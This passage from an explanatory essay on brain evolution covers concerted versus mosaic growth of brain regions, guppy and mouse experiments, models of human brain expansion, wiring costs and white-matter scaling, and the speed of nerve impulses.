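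*Length of the Neurogenic Period* explains that this disproportionate effect depends on the type of division. If each extra division produces one neuron and one progenitor, the number of progenitors stays constant and the number of neurons grows only in proportion to the extra time. The neocortex produces neurons for 9 or 10 days in mice and about 110 days in humans. The number of rounds of division differs by a smaller factor, because progenitors in the primate cortex divide more slowly than those in rodents.

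Charvet (2017) reports that the cortex and the cerebellum, a folded structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, produce neurons for longer than the thalamus and the medulla. As schedules lengthen, certain types of neuron also become disproportionately common within the cortex and the cerebellum. In the cortex, these are upper-layer neurons, which mostly connect one part of the cortex with another.

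The rule works less well inside the cortex. Neurons in the frontal cortex finish forming earlier than those elsewhere, yet the frontal cortex takes up a larger share of large brains. *Distinct developmental growth patterns account for the disproportionate expansion* describes the mechanism as unclear. Montgomery, Mundy and Barton write in *Brain evolution and development* that neurons in the frontal cortex become more thinly spread as brains get larger, so its volume grows faster than its number of neurons. Extra rounds of cell division cannot explain this growth, but more wiring between neurons might explain part of it.

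Montgomery and colleagues also object that the neocortex and the cerebellum keep a fairly constant ratio of neurons across mammals, even though the ratio of their volumes varies a lot. This is weaker evidence against "late equals large", because both regions produce neurons late and should gain them together under that rule. Their comparison between groups of mammals is stronger evidence against the rule, because primates have many more cortical neurons than rodents with brains of the same size. A mammal's total brain size therefore does not determine how many neurons its cortex has.

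### Regions that work together

In 2000, Paul Harvey and Robert Barton, a co-author of that review, had challenged the concerted explanation using much of the same data on primates and insectivores. They found that the neocortex is about five times as large in primates as in insectivores after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. Biologists call such a jump between groups a grade shift. Barton and Harvey also found that regions with strong anatomical and functional connections tended to change size together, even after they had removed the effect of changes elsewhere in the brain.

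Willemet re-examined the question with data on 376 species. A single factor, essentially brain size, again explained 95 per cent of the variance, but the scaling rules differed between groups. Willemet compared each region with a "core" made up of the medulla, the midbrain and two structures deep in the forebrain. His exponents imply the following growth when the core becomes ten times as large:

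| Group | Neocortex | Cerebellum | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insectivores | 14 times | 12 times | 8 times |
| Carnivores | 20 times | 14 times | 9 times |
| Prosimians (lemurs and their relatives) | 13 times | 12 times | 9 times |
| Simians (monkeys and apes) | 21 times | 19 times | 9 times |

The pattern Finlay and Darlington found holds in all four groups. The neocortex grows fastest, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, lags behind the core. But for the same growth of the core, a monkey's neocortex gains about 50% more than an insectivore's, so either the developmental schedule has changed between the groups or selection has overridden it.

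These comparisons use adult brains, in which two different causes can produce the same pattern. If an animal evolves larger eyes, it may need more neurons in its visual cortex and in the visual part of its thalamus, which passes signals from the eyes to the cortex. The sizes of all three will be correlated across species whether selection enlarges each in turn through separate genes or one gene controls the growth of all of them. Barton and Harvey's result counts against a single programme for the whole brain, but development could still link particular pairs of regions.

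The explanations differ on whether the same genetic variants affect several regions. If the same variants do, selection on one region also changes the others. Biologists can test this by selecting for the size of one region and measuring the rest, or by mapping the variants that influence each region.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Researchers at Stockholm University have done the selection experiment with guppies, small fish that breed quickly in the laboratory. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* describes how they first selected for the size of the whole brain. A brain can only be weighed after death, so the researchers let each pair breed at least twice, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They bred from the offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and separately from the offspring of those with the smallest.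 They ran three independent replicates, each starting with 75 pairs.

After two generations, the brains of the two kinds of line differed in size by 9 per cent. After five, they differed by 15.4 per cent in size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. A response this fast must have come from variants that the wild-caught ancestors already carried. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* traces the difference largely to the activity of one gene, which influences how many neurons progenitors produce.

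The fish with larger brains did better in some learning tests, chose mates more accurately and avoided predators more effectively. But brain size did not predict their learning strategy in a test that repeatedly reversed which choice earned a reward. The larger-brained fish also had fewer offspring, a weaker innate immune response and a shorter natural lifespan, and the females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. These disadvantages are one reason why a species might not already have a larger brain. They appeared in well-fed laboratory fish and may be worse where food is scarce.

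The same group then tested whether a single region could change alone. In *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size*, Fong, Rogell and colleagues (2021) bred guppies for a large or small telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain. The telencephalon is the front part of the brain, which in mammals includes the cortex. By the fourth generation, its size differed by about 10 per cent between the large and small lines, while none of the five other regions they measured differed significantly. The telencephalon was also larger in the large lines, and smaller in the small lines, than the average in any of 16 wild populations in Trinidad.

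The evidence against coupling is stronger for some regions than for others. For the optic tectum, which processes vision, the 95 per cent interval runs from a decrease of about 5 per cent to an increase of about 2 per cent, so it clearly did not change along with the telencephalon. For the cerebellum and the olfactory bulbs, the intervals include increases of more than 10 per cent. Those regions could have changed as much as the telencephalon without the experiment detecting it.

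Fong and colleagues found no reduction in offspring among the fish with a larger telencephalon, whereas the fish with larger whole brains had fewer. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* adds that nobody has reported a smaller gut in these lines either, and that shoals of the fish reached decisions faster when threatened by a model predator. In Triki, Fong and colleagues' *Experimental mosaic brain evolution improves main executive function abilities in the guppy*, the fish with a larger telencephalon also did better in tests of executive functions, the mental processes that control goal-directed behaviour. Enlarging one useful region therefore seems to give some of the benefits of a larger brain with fewer of the drawbacks, which fits the calculation at the start of this section. Some of the difference may be due to the smaller change, since a 10 per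 cent larger telencephalon adds much less tissue than a 15 per cent larger brain.

Guppies can also evolve in a concerted way. When biologists moved wild guppies to streams with fewer predators, relative brain size in the new populations ranged from 2 per cent lower to 12.5 per cent higher than before. *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases* reports that the differences were spread evenly over the brain's regions. The same species can therefore show either pattern, so a concerted change in the wild does not mean that the fish could not have evolved a mosaic one.

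It is uncertain how far this applies to mammals. Fish produce new neurons throughout life, whereas mammals produce nearly all of theirs before or soon after birth. A 10 per cent difference is also small compared with the fivefold difference between the neocortex of primates and that of insectivores.

### Separate genes for separate parts

The best genetic evidence in mammals comes from mice. Beatty and Laughlin (2006), in *Genomic regulation of natural variation in cortical and noncortical brain volume*, used 34 inbred strains descended from the same two parent strains. Each strain has its own fixed mixture of the two parents' DNA. If strains with one parent's version of a stretch of DNA tend to have a larger cortex, that stretch probably contains a variant that affects the cortex. They measured 155 brains and adjusted the volumes for body size and age. More than half of the remaining variation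 was genetic. The strongest association for the neocortex was on chromosome 11, and the strongest for the rest of the brain was on chromosome 19.

With so few strains, the study could detect only variants with large effects. A later analysis of about 10,000 mice, which Fong and colleagues cite, also found that non-overlapping parts of the genome regulated different brain regions. Montgomery and colleagues conclude from such studies that genetic links between regions are too weak to have prevented the regions from evolving separately.

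Avin, Currie and Montgomery (2021), in *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration*, point out a gap in this argument. Genetic studies within a species examine its existing variants, many of which may be slightly harmful and persist only because selection is too weak to remove them. Large evolutionary changes may instead have relied on new mutations with bigger effects, which could change many regions at once. The mouse results show that mutations affecting one region exist, but they don't show that such mutations produced the large changes.

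Comparisons between species help to fill this gap, because they show that development has changed locally. Montgomery and colleagues describe three ways:

- In blind cavefish, the signal that assigns early cells to different regions has spread over a wider area, and the hypothalamus, which regulates bodily functions such as hunger, is larger.
- In parrots and songbirds, the telencephalon starts producing neurons later than in other birds. Its progenitors have longer to multiply, so it ends up larger.
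- Progenitors can also divide faster without any change to the schedule. Faster division before the first neurons form explains much of the difference in brain size between chickens and bobwhite quail. In that case the change affected the brain broadly, but a change in one region would enlarge only that region.

In parrots and songbirds, a later developmental schedule enlarged one brain region, consistent with "late equals large". But only that region's schedule changed, which violates the main assumption behind the idea. Some human-specific genes, such as *ARHGAP11B*, likewise act mainly on the developing cortex.

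### When coupling is an advantage

Even if regions can vary separately, coupling them may sometimes be useful. Avin and colleagues explored this with a computer model of animals whose brains consist of several components. The model has three main settings:

- *D*, developmental coupling. When *D* is 1, a mutation changes all components together. When *D* is 0, it changes them separately.
- *F*, functional dependence, which is how much the value of one component depends on the size of the others.
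- *B*/*C*, the average benefit of extra brain tissue divided by its cost.

In one set of simulations, populations of 100 animals with the same *D* evolved for 100 generations, with mutations that changed size by 5 per cent. The researchers ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared the largest component with the smallest. As expected, strong developmental coupling kept the components in proportion. But strong functional dependence also kept them fairly well matched when *D* was 0, meaning that development did not link them at all. The model confirms that correlated sizes are not evidence of a developmental constraint.

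In other simulations, three groups of 100 animals competed, one each with *D* = 0, *D* = 0.5 and *D* = 1. With *B*/*C* at 1.5, fully coupled brains usually won if the components depended heavily on one another, because one mutation could enlarge all of them together. Uncoupled brains usually won if the components did separate jobs, because they could enlarge a useful component without enlarging the others. Half-coupled animals rarely won.

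Unexpectedly, uncoupled brains had their greatest advantage when the ratio of extra tissue's benefit to its cost (*B*/*C*) was intermediate. Coupled brains did better when the ratio was high (*B*/*C* = 2), because growing unneeded regions did little harm, and when it was low (*B*/*C* = 0.5), probably because a coupled brain can shrink everywhere at once. A limit on total brain size also favoured uncoupled brains, since a region could then grow only if others did not.

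Avin and colleagues conclude that developmental coupling can be an adaptation and is unlikely to persist as a constraint, because changing conditions favour different degrees of coupling. Finlay and other supporters of the concerted explanation first described coupling as a possible constraint, but they too now mostly regard it as a mechanism that evolved because it keeps the parts of the brain in proportion.

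The conclusion assumes that mutation can produce every type of animal in the simulated competitions. All the types are present from the start, so the model shows only which would win. If early steps in brain development are as entrenched as the folding of the eye or the arches of the throat, uncoupled variants might never arise. The evidence from guppies, mice and songbirds makes this unlikely for modest changes, and *Exploring Larval Axolotl Brain Development* (2026) found signs of both coupled and separate growth within a single developing brain.

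An engineer who could adjust one region's developmental schedule could escape a developmental link, but a functional link would remain. An enlarged visual cortex is of little use if the eye and the thalamus supply no more information, so the engineer would have to enlarge the whole visual system, though not necessarily the whole brain.

### A model of human brain expansion

The human brain tripled in size over about four million years. In 2024 the evolutionary biologist Mauricio González-Forero published a model in which the brain expanded with no direct selection on it, even though such growth suggests strong selection for intelligence. The model treats the brain as a single organ, so it doesn't address whether the brain's parts can grow separately. It concerns a similar link between the brain and the rest of the body.

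The model follows a female through life in steps of a tenth of a year. At each age, her genotype determines how she divides the energy available for growth among her brain, her reproductive tissue (the ovarian follicles, which contain the eggs) and the rest of her body. Her brain acquires skills, which bring in energy. The inputs include the measured energy costs of different tissues, an estimate of the energy cost of memory, how much extra energy she gets as her skill increases, and the kinds of challenge she faces in obtaining food. Some are ecological, such as finding food alone, while others involve cooperation or competition.

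González-Forero started the simulation with a genotype that produced a brain and body of about the size of an australopithecine's, an early relative of humans:

| Adult female | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Under 0.5 kg | About 1.3 kg |
| Body | About 35 kg | About 50 kg |
| Brain size relative to that expected for a mammal of the same weight | 3 times | 6 times |

He also reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of six species of the genus *Homo* by changing only the mix of challenges and the returns to skill. In the model, large brains evolved when moderately difficult ecological challenges were common and skilled individuals could keep improving. He suggests that culture made this continued improvement possible by giving people more to learn from others, though the model does not simulate culture.

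Fertility in the model depends only on the amount of reproductive tissue, and the chance of survival is constant. Selection therefore acts directly on reproductive tissue and on nothing else. The brain evolves according to

change in brain size at age *a* = *ι* × Σⱼ *L*(*a*, *j*) × *S*(*j*)

Here *ι* measures the supply of mutations, and *S*(*j*) is the strength of selection on reproductive tissue at age *j*. *L*(*a*, *j*) is the genetic covariance between brain size at age *a* and reproductive tissue at age *j*, which is how much mutations tend to change both together. The sum runs over all ages. If *L* is zero at all ages, brain size stays the same however strong selection is.

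The covariance arises because all the body's tissues are built from the same energy budget. A larger brain can acquire more skill, which brings in energy that can later build reproductive tissue. Selection favours more of that tissue, but the available mutations that increase it late in life also enlarge the brain. González-Forero concludes that developmental constraints diverted the effect of selection, so that the brain expanded even though selection did not directly favour a larger one. The expansion was nearly at right angles to the change that selection would have produced if every trait could vary freely.

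This gives "constraint" an unusual role, since biologists more often invoke constraints to explain why something failed to evolve. But the model assumes that selection does not act directly on the brain. In it, being cleverer does not help an individual survive longer, attract a better mate or protect her children. And if a larger brain leads to more energy, and more energy to more offspring, many biologists would say that selection favoured a larger brain. González-Forero would call the benefit indirect, because it passes through another tissue. The disagreement is partly about words, though the model shows that the ability to turn skill into energy could have been enough for a larger brain to evolve.

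The match with six species is also weaker evidence than it sounds. For each species, the model has to reproduce two numbers, adult brain size and adult body size, and its user can adjust both the mix of challenges and the returns to skill to fit them. González-Forero also chose the starting genotype by hand because it allowed the brain to expand. In the scenario for modern humans, he drew other genotypes at random and let them develop without evolving. Among these, a 10 per cent larger body went with a brain about 5 per cent larger, compared with about 19 per cent larger along the evolved path. None of the random genotypes produced a brain and body of human proportions.

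Details that he did not fit the model to are a better test, and the results are mixed. The simulated females evolved to start reproducing later and to have a growth spurt in adolescence, as humans did. But their brains grew too slowly, with the greatest investment at ages 4 to 8 and 9 to 12, whereas a real child's brain reaches about 90 per cent of its adult size by the age of six. The model also puts the first menstruation before the adolescent growth spurt, but in girls it usually comes after. An earlier version, which searched for the best life plan instead of simulating evolution, got the order right.

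### The birth canal

The mother's body may also limit the size of the human brain. According to the obstetrical dilemma hypothesis, babies have to be born early, with a brain less than a third of its adult size, because the head must fit through the mother's pelvis and a wider pelvis would make walking on two legs less efficient. In 2012 the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed instead that birth happens when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can keep supplying. Barton and Capellini (2011), in *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals*, found that across mammals, brain growth before birth is correlated with the length of pregnancy, and brain growth after birth with the length of suckling. This supports the general idea that mothers' energy limits brain growth. Both explanations can be true, since there is no advantage in a pelvis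 wider than the largest head a mother has the energy to grow. Neither sets a firm limit on adult brain size, because most of the human brain's growth takes place after birth. Caesarean section removes the need for the head to fit through the pelvis, but it does not increase the energy a mother can supply.

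## The wiring of the cortex and the cost of a larger brain

As a brain gets larger, its wiring has to grow faster than its number of neurons to keep them equally well connected. A neuron sends signals down a long fibre called an axon and receives them mostly through shorter branches called dendrites. Every axon takes up space, and it uses energy because the cell has to pump charged atoms back across its membrane after each signal. A longer axon has more membrane, so it uses more energy. It also delays signals more, takes longer to grow and, as in the horse's laryngeal nerve, is harder to keep supplied.

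The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued in 1899 that nerve cells have shapes that save space, time and matter. *Dendritic and Axonal Wiring Optimization of Cortical GABAergic Interneurons* (Anton-Sanchez, Bielza and colleagues, 2016) starts from this principle. The three savings can conflict, because a thicker axon or a direct route to every target saves time but uses more space and matter.

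### Why every neuron cannot connect to every other

If each of *n* neurons sent a connection to every other, there would be *n*(*n* − 1) connections. That is 90 for ten neurons, 9,900 for a hundred and nearly a million for a thousand. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to Gawrylewski in *The brain, solved*. Connecting every neuron to every other would take 74 million times as many synapses. Packed as densely as synapses are now, they would fill a cube about 45 metres wide. At the speed researchers measured in giraffe nerves, a signal would take almost a second to cross it.

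Real nervous systems use a small share of their possible connections, and larger nervous systems use a smaller share. The worm figures below come from *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* (Kaiser and Hilgetag, 2006), and the fly figures come from *Inferring Latent Geometries in Weighted Spatio-Functional Networks* (Cerioli and Cerioli, 2026).

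| Nervous system | Neurons | Connections | Share of possible connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 277 | 2,105 | 2.8% |
| Fruit fly brain | 139,255 | 80.2 million contacts | At most 0.4% |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion synapses | At most one in 74 million |

The last two shares are upper limits because one pair of neurons can have several contacts.

Adding wire to the cortex only works up to a point. Chklovskii and Stevens (1999), in *Wiring Optimization in the Brain*, calculated that a "wiring catastrophe" occurs when wire fills 60 per cent of the tissue. Extra wire pushes neurons apart, which makes all the other wires longer. A simplified calculation gives the same figure. Suppose that distances in the tissue grow by a factor *x* and that signals must still arrive on time:

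1. The volume of the tissue grows by a factor of *x*³.
2. Signals have to travel *x* times as fast. Speed in a thin axon without myelin grows only as the square root of the diameter, so the diameter has to grow by *x*² and the cross-section by *x*⁴.
3. The axon is also *x* times as long, so its volume grows by *x*⁵.

Let *w* measure the number of wires and *N* the volume of everything else. In suitable units, the total volume is *x*³ = *N* + *wx*⁵, so *w* = (*x*³ − *N*)/*x*⁵. This is largest when *x*³ = 5*N*/2, at which point wire fills three fifths of the tissue. If the tissue swells further, it has room for fewer wires that deliver signals on time. A brain can exceed this maximum only with slower signals or different wires.

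### The white-matter law

Axons between distant parts of the cortex run through the white matter, which lies beneath the folded sheet of grey matter that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared the volumes of white and grey matter in 59 species of mammal, from shrews to elephants. They found that white matter volume grows roughly as the 1.23 power of grey matter volume, so a species with ten times as much grey matter as another typically has about 17 times as much white matter.

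Their explanation rests on two assumptions. Each square millimetre of cortex sends out the same total cross-section of long axons, and the brain's layout keeps those axons as short as possible on average. The exponent then follows from the geometry:

1. The total cross-section of the axons is proportional to the area of the cortex, which is its volume *G* divided by its thickness *T*.
2. The average length of the axons grows with the width of the brain, or as *G*^(1/3).
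3. The volume of white matter is cross-section times length, so it grows as *G*^(4/3)/*T*.
4. Thickness grows only slightly with volume, as about *G*^0.10. The exponent is therefore 4/3 − 0.10, or about 1.23.

The extra white matter adds only modestly to the brain's volume at first. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate*, give an average volume of 905 cm³ for the human cerebrum (the brain without the cerebellum and brainstem), of which 48 per cent is white matter. If the rest of the cerebrum doubled in volume and the white matter followed the law, the cerebrum would reach about 1,960 cm³, only 8 per cent more than if everything had doubled. If the rest grew tenfold, the cerebrum would be a third larger than if everything had grown tenfold.

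Later studies found different exponents. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, measured 45 mammal species. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* covers 18 monkeys and apes, and Ardesch and colleagues compared 14 primates.

| Animals | Exponent | White matter when grey matter grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 59 mammals | 1.23 | 17 times |
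| 45 mammals | 1.28 | 19 times |
| 18 monkeys and apes | 1.18 | 15 times |
| 14 primates | 1.10 | 13 times |

The 95 per cent interval for the 14 primates runs from 0.99 to 1.21, so it just excludes Zhang and Sejnowski's figure. Ardesch and colleagues also point out that white matter does not outgrow grey matter in hoofed animals such as giraffes and deer. In *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, Mota and colleagues (2019) reject a universal law based on minimal wiring and instead derive the proportion of white matter from how the cortex folds.

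The differences between groups are clearer when cortices are compared by their number of neurons. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that cortical volume grows as the 1.65 power of the number of neurons in rodents but as the 0.97 power in primates. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent's cortex would be about 45 times as large and a primate's about nine times. The same geometry applies to both groups, so most of this difference must come from the size and arrangement of their cells.

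### How much wire could a worm save?

If selection has minimised wiring, rearranging the parts of a nervous system should increase the total length of wire. The best animal for testing this is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. Researchers have mapped each of its neurons.

The worm's eleven ganglia, or clusters of neurons, could be arranged along its body in about 40 million different orders. In his 1991 report *Network Optimization in the Brain*, Christopher Cherniak found that the actual order needs less wiring than any other.

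In 2006 Beth Chen, David Hall and Dmitri Chklovskii calculated where each of 279 neurons in *C. elegans* should sit to minimize the cost of wiring, including connections to sense organs and muscles. Most neurons were close to their calculated positions, but some were far from them. *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* reports that the match was closest when cost grew with the square of distance, so that a connection ten times as long cost a hundred times as much.

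Kaiser and Hilgetag found much more room for improvement. They used simulated annealing, a computer search that accepts some changes for the worse at first and fewer as it proceeds. It can therefore leave a local optimum, unlike an adaptive walk. The search rearranged neurons among the existing positions, kept every connection, and found a layout with 48 per cent less wire.

| Parts that could move | Wire counted | Result |
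|---|---|---|
| 11 ganglia | Between ganglia | Actual order is the best |
| 279 neurons | Between neurons, and to sense organs and muscles | Most neurons near the best position |
| 277 neurons | Between neurons | 48 per cent less wire possible |

The first and last results are compatible, because a layout can have its ganglia in the best order and still have neurons in the wrong places within and between them. The 48 per cent figure is probably too high, because a neuron that senses touch at the nose needs a connection to the nose wherever its cell body lies. In reply to such concerns, Kaiser and Hilgetag wrote that connections to muscles make up less than 6 per cent of the worm's total, and that shifting the neurons at random by about a tenth of the worm's length hardly changed the result.

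They also examined 95 areas of the cortex of macaque monkeys, joined by 2,402 connections. Rearranging the areas could save 32 per cent of the wire. But areas differ greatly in size, and putting a large one in a small one's place would push its neighbours aside. When the researchers allowed only swaps between areas of nearly equal size, the saving fell to 12.5 per cent.

The macaque cortex is still arranged much better than chance. Every layout in a random sample needed at least 14 per cent more wire than the real one. Yet 29 per cent of all possible swaps of two areas would shorten the wiring. If wire length were all that mattered and a mutation could swap two areas, the macaque cortex would not even be on a local peak.

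### A trade-off and an unexplained remainder

Long connections may be worth the extra wire because they reduce the number of neurons a signal has to pass through. In a ring of 1,000 neurons, each connected to the five nearest on either side, a signal needs 100 steps to reach the opposite side. Adding one connection straight across the ring reduces this to a single step and increases the total wire by only about 2 per cent.

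Kaiser and Hilgetag tested this by leaving the neurons or areas in place and replacing their connections with the shortest possible ones. This saved up to 90 per cent of the wire but significantly increased the average number of steps between them. Each extra step adds delay and noise. A single synapse fails to pass on a signal 50 to 90 per cent of the time, so brains need many synapses in parallel, and a signal is more likely to be lost in a longer chain. An animal with less wire could therefore easily be worse off.

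This trade-off explains why distant areas are connected, but not why those areas are far apart in the first place. The layouts that shortened the wiring by 48 per cent in the worm and 32 per cent in the macaque kept all the real connections, so the number of steps between parts stayed the same. Something else must keep the parts where they are, such as the positions of eyes and muscles, the sizes of cortical areas, or the way an embryo grows.

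The evidence that selection has shortened routes is also weaker than it first appears, because almost any network with some long connections has short routes. The real networks scored close to 0 on a scale where 0 is the fewest steps possible and 1 the most, but so did networks with random connections, which scored between 0.01 and 0.02.

*Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* extends the placement test to people. None of the 280 participants had a brain layout that minimised wire. Simulated communication between regions suggested that the actual layout supports patterns of activity useful for thinking, which would make at least part of the extra wire worthwhile, though the evidence for this benefit so far comes only from the simulation.

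### Evidence from whole-brain maps

A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system. In September 2026 an international team published one for a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons. It includes the nerve cord as well as the brain, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A placement test using this map could therefore also count much of the wire leading towards the muscles.

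Cerioli and Cerioli used the earlier map of a female fly's brain to estimate how far distance explains which neurons connect. In their model, the tendency of two neurons to connect is proportional to

(1 − *λ*) × e^(−*d*/*r*) + *λ* × e^(−*f*/*σ*)

where *d* is the physical distance between them and *f* is their distance in an invented space that places neurons with similar connections close together. The constants *r* and *σ* set how quickly the tendency falls with each distance. If *λ* is 0, only physical distance matters, and if it is 1, physical distance is irrelevant.

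The estimate was 0.19 in the optic lobes, where neighbouring neurons handle neighbouring parts of the image. It was 0.75 in the central complex, which helps the fly navigate, and 0.79 in the antennal lobes, which process smells. Cerioli and Cerioli attribute the high values to function. But the model infers *f* from the connections, so a high *λ* shows that distance explains little of the wiring, not what explains the rest. The range does suggest that saving wire matters most where the task is spatial.

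*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) tests performance more directly. The researchers combined the fly's measured wiring with a model of its compound eye and tested the combined model on several visual tasks. Randomly rewired versions were sometimes more accurate, but they had many more long connections and needed much more wire. The real network's accuracy was close to the best the researchers found for the amount of wire it uses. This is good evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and wire, though the comparison covers only the alternatives they tried.

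A mixture of short and long connections need not result from selection for economy. In *Analytically tractable model of synaptic crowding explains emergent small-world structure* (2026), neurons add connections by a local rule based on how crowded their synapses are. Although the rule does not include distance, the number of connections of length *d* falls as 1/*d*, so there are as many between 1 and 2 millimetres long as between 10 and 20. Selection may have done little to shape such a pattern.

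Length may also be the wrong measure of economy. In the shortest network joining a set of points, each fork splits only two ways, and the branches at each fork lie in one plane and meet at 120 degrees. Meng, Piazza and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks*, looked for these features in human and fly neurons, blood vessels, trees, corals and a small plant. Most forks in the human neurons split two ways, but 21 per cent of the branching and end points the team classified did not fit that pattern, and the angles varied widely.

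A model that minimises surface area fits the forks much better. It predicts that two forks merge into a three-way split when the branches are thick compared with the gap between them, and that thin side branches leave at right angles. The team found 4,003 of these in the human neurons, and 98 per cent ended in a synapse. Minimising surface area makes sense because a cell has to build and maintain its membrane. However, the networks were on average 25 per cent longer than the shortest possible ones, and the model applies only to local branching, so it doesn't show that the extra length is necessary.

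### Four ways to limit the cost

Larger brains save wire by making a smaller share of the possible connections between their parts. Ardesch and colleagues divided each hemisphere of the cortex into 50 areas and used brain scans to estimate which ones were connected. The share fell from 52 per cent in the galago, a primate with a brain smaller than a walnut, to between 31 and 37 per cent in great apes, including humans. In *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, Changizi (2001) estimated that the share of neurons to which each neuron connects falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of grey-matter volume, so it more than halves when the volume grows tenfold.

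Changizi also calculated that any part of the cortex can still reach any other in about two steps. This can hardly be true of single human neurons, though it is more plausible for whole areas. Even if each neuron connects to 10,000 others, a signal can reach at most 100 million of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons in two steps.

Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up more space. If a brain becomes twice as wide, signals have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time. A myelinated axon then needs about twice the diameter, which gives it about four times the cross-section. Because it is also twice as long, it takes up about eight times the volume. A brain has room to do this for a few urgent connections but not for all of them.

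More local processing reduces the need for long connections. In the galago, 36 per cent of connections were no longer than a fifth of the length of the brain, compared with 60 per cent in humans. Neighbouring areas were also more densely interconnected in larger brains, while routes between distant areas had more steps. The human cerebrum therefore has only about three times as much white matter per square centimetre of cortex as the galago's, although it is about seven times as wide.

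A brain can also divide its work between the hemispheres. The corpus callosum, the main bundle of axons between them, has a cross-section of 1 cm² for every 90 cm² of cortex in the galago, 132 cm² in the chimpanzee and 211 cm² in humans. Keeping a task on one side helps if it needs fast exchanges. Ardesch and colleagues found that the two hemispheres' connections differ more in larger brains, as one would expect if they specialise. Specialisation reduces redundancy, so a stroke on one side may destroy an ability that the other side lacks.

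The scans behind these measurements miss some connections and show others that don't exist. Some brains were scanned after death, and several species are represented by only one animal. The measurements also show how large brains are wired, but not that selection to save wiring caused the pattern. Still, sparser connections and local processing clearly save the most wiring, while thick axons and specialised hemispheres mainly keep urgent tasks fast.

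### Which costs would any computer face?

Some of the disadvantages of a larger brain come from geometry. Any device with *n* parts of a fixed size has to be at least about *n*^(1/3) parts wide. If each part connects to a fixed number of others scattered throughout the device, the total length of wire grows as *n*^(4/3), so ten times as many parts need about 22 times as much wire. Zhang and Sejnowski's derivation has the same exponent, 4/3, before the correction for thickness. This scaling applies to silicon as much as to cells, and chip designers also have to keep most connections short.

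This pressure also affects artificial neural networks. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), networks learned positions for their units as well as connections between them. When the training penalised long connections more heavily, the networks divided more clearly into modules, groups of units with many connections inside the group and few outside it. Local processing is therefore likely to develop wherever long connections are penalised, whatever the network is made of.

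Engineers can reduce the effect of the geometric limit in ways that a brain cannot. A computer network can attach an address to each message, so that millions of pairs of computers can share one cable. Each pair then does not need its own wire, though messages may have to queue. An axon carries only one neuron's signals and delivers them to the same synapses every time. Engineers can also choose wires that are thinner than axons or carry signals much faster.

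The remaining constraints come from growing a brain out of living cells. An axon has to stay alive along its whole length and grow to its target through tissue that is still growing. The difference between rodents and primates shows how much the type of cell can matter. Growth probably also constrains the positions of cortical areas, because an embryo forms them from one continuous sheet. A mutation that moved an area without redirecting the axons that grow towards it would probably leave the animal worse off.

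An engineer who could redesign the embryo might cross that valley, but would gain little from tidier wiring alone. If the macaque's 12.5 per cent saving applied to all the white matter of a human cerebrum, it would free about 54 cm³, or 6 per cent of the cerebrum's volume. Many healthy people's brains differ in volume by more than that.

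## The nerve impulse: speed, firing rate and noise

A faster kind of wire could change a brain far more than a tidier layout. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while an electrical signal in a good cable travels at about half the speed of light. Every animal with a nervous system sends signals by letting ions (charged atoms) flow across cell membranes. Either this is the best that cells made mostly of salty water can do, or animals still use a slow method because no lineage could switch to a better one.

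### How an impulse travels

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) more negative than the outside. Pumps in the membrane maintain the difference by pushing sodium ions out and potassium ions in. The membrane also contains ion channels, protein pores that open or close depending on the voltage. A nerve impulse, or action potential, happens in four steps:

1. A nearby change in voltage makes the inside of the axon less negative. At about −55 millivolts, sodium channels start to open in large numbers.
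2. Sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. In less than a millisecond the inside becomes positive.
3. The sodium channels shut. Slower potassium channels open, and potassium flows out until the inside is negative again.
4. Some of the current spreads along the axon and starts the same process in the next stretch. The stretch behind cannot fire again for about a millisecond, so the impulse doesn't turn back.

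The axon rebuilds the signal at full strength as it goes, so an impulse can travel several metres through a poor conductor without fading. But the channels in each stretch take time to open, which makes the impulse slow. The axon also needs time to recover after each impulse, which limits a neuron to about 1,000 impulses per second.

In an axon without myelin, an impulse's speed grows only with the square root of the axon's diameter. This is because the distance that current spreads along the axon also grows with the square root of the diameter, while the membrane takes the same time to respond at any diameter. An axon *d* micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in diameter carries impulses at roughly √*d* metres per second.

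Myelin covers an axon except at short gaps, and the impulse in effect jumps from one gap to the next. On an axon twice as thick, the gaps are about twice as far apart, but each jump takes about the same time. The speed is therefore proportional to the diameter *d*, at roughly 6*d*.

A human brain is about 15 cm long. Signals would cross it in these times:

| Signal path | Speed | Time to cross 15 cm | Round trips per second |
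|---|---|---|---|
| Axon 1 micrometre thick, no myelin | 1 m/s | 150 milliseconds | 3 |
| Axon 1 micrometre thick, with myelin | 6 m/s | 25 milliseconds | 20 |
| Fastest axons | 100 m/s | 1.5 milliseconds | 330 |
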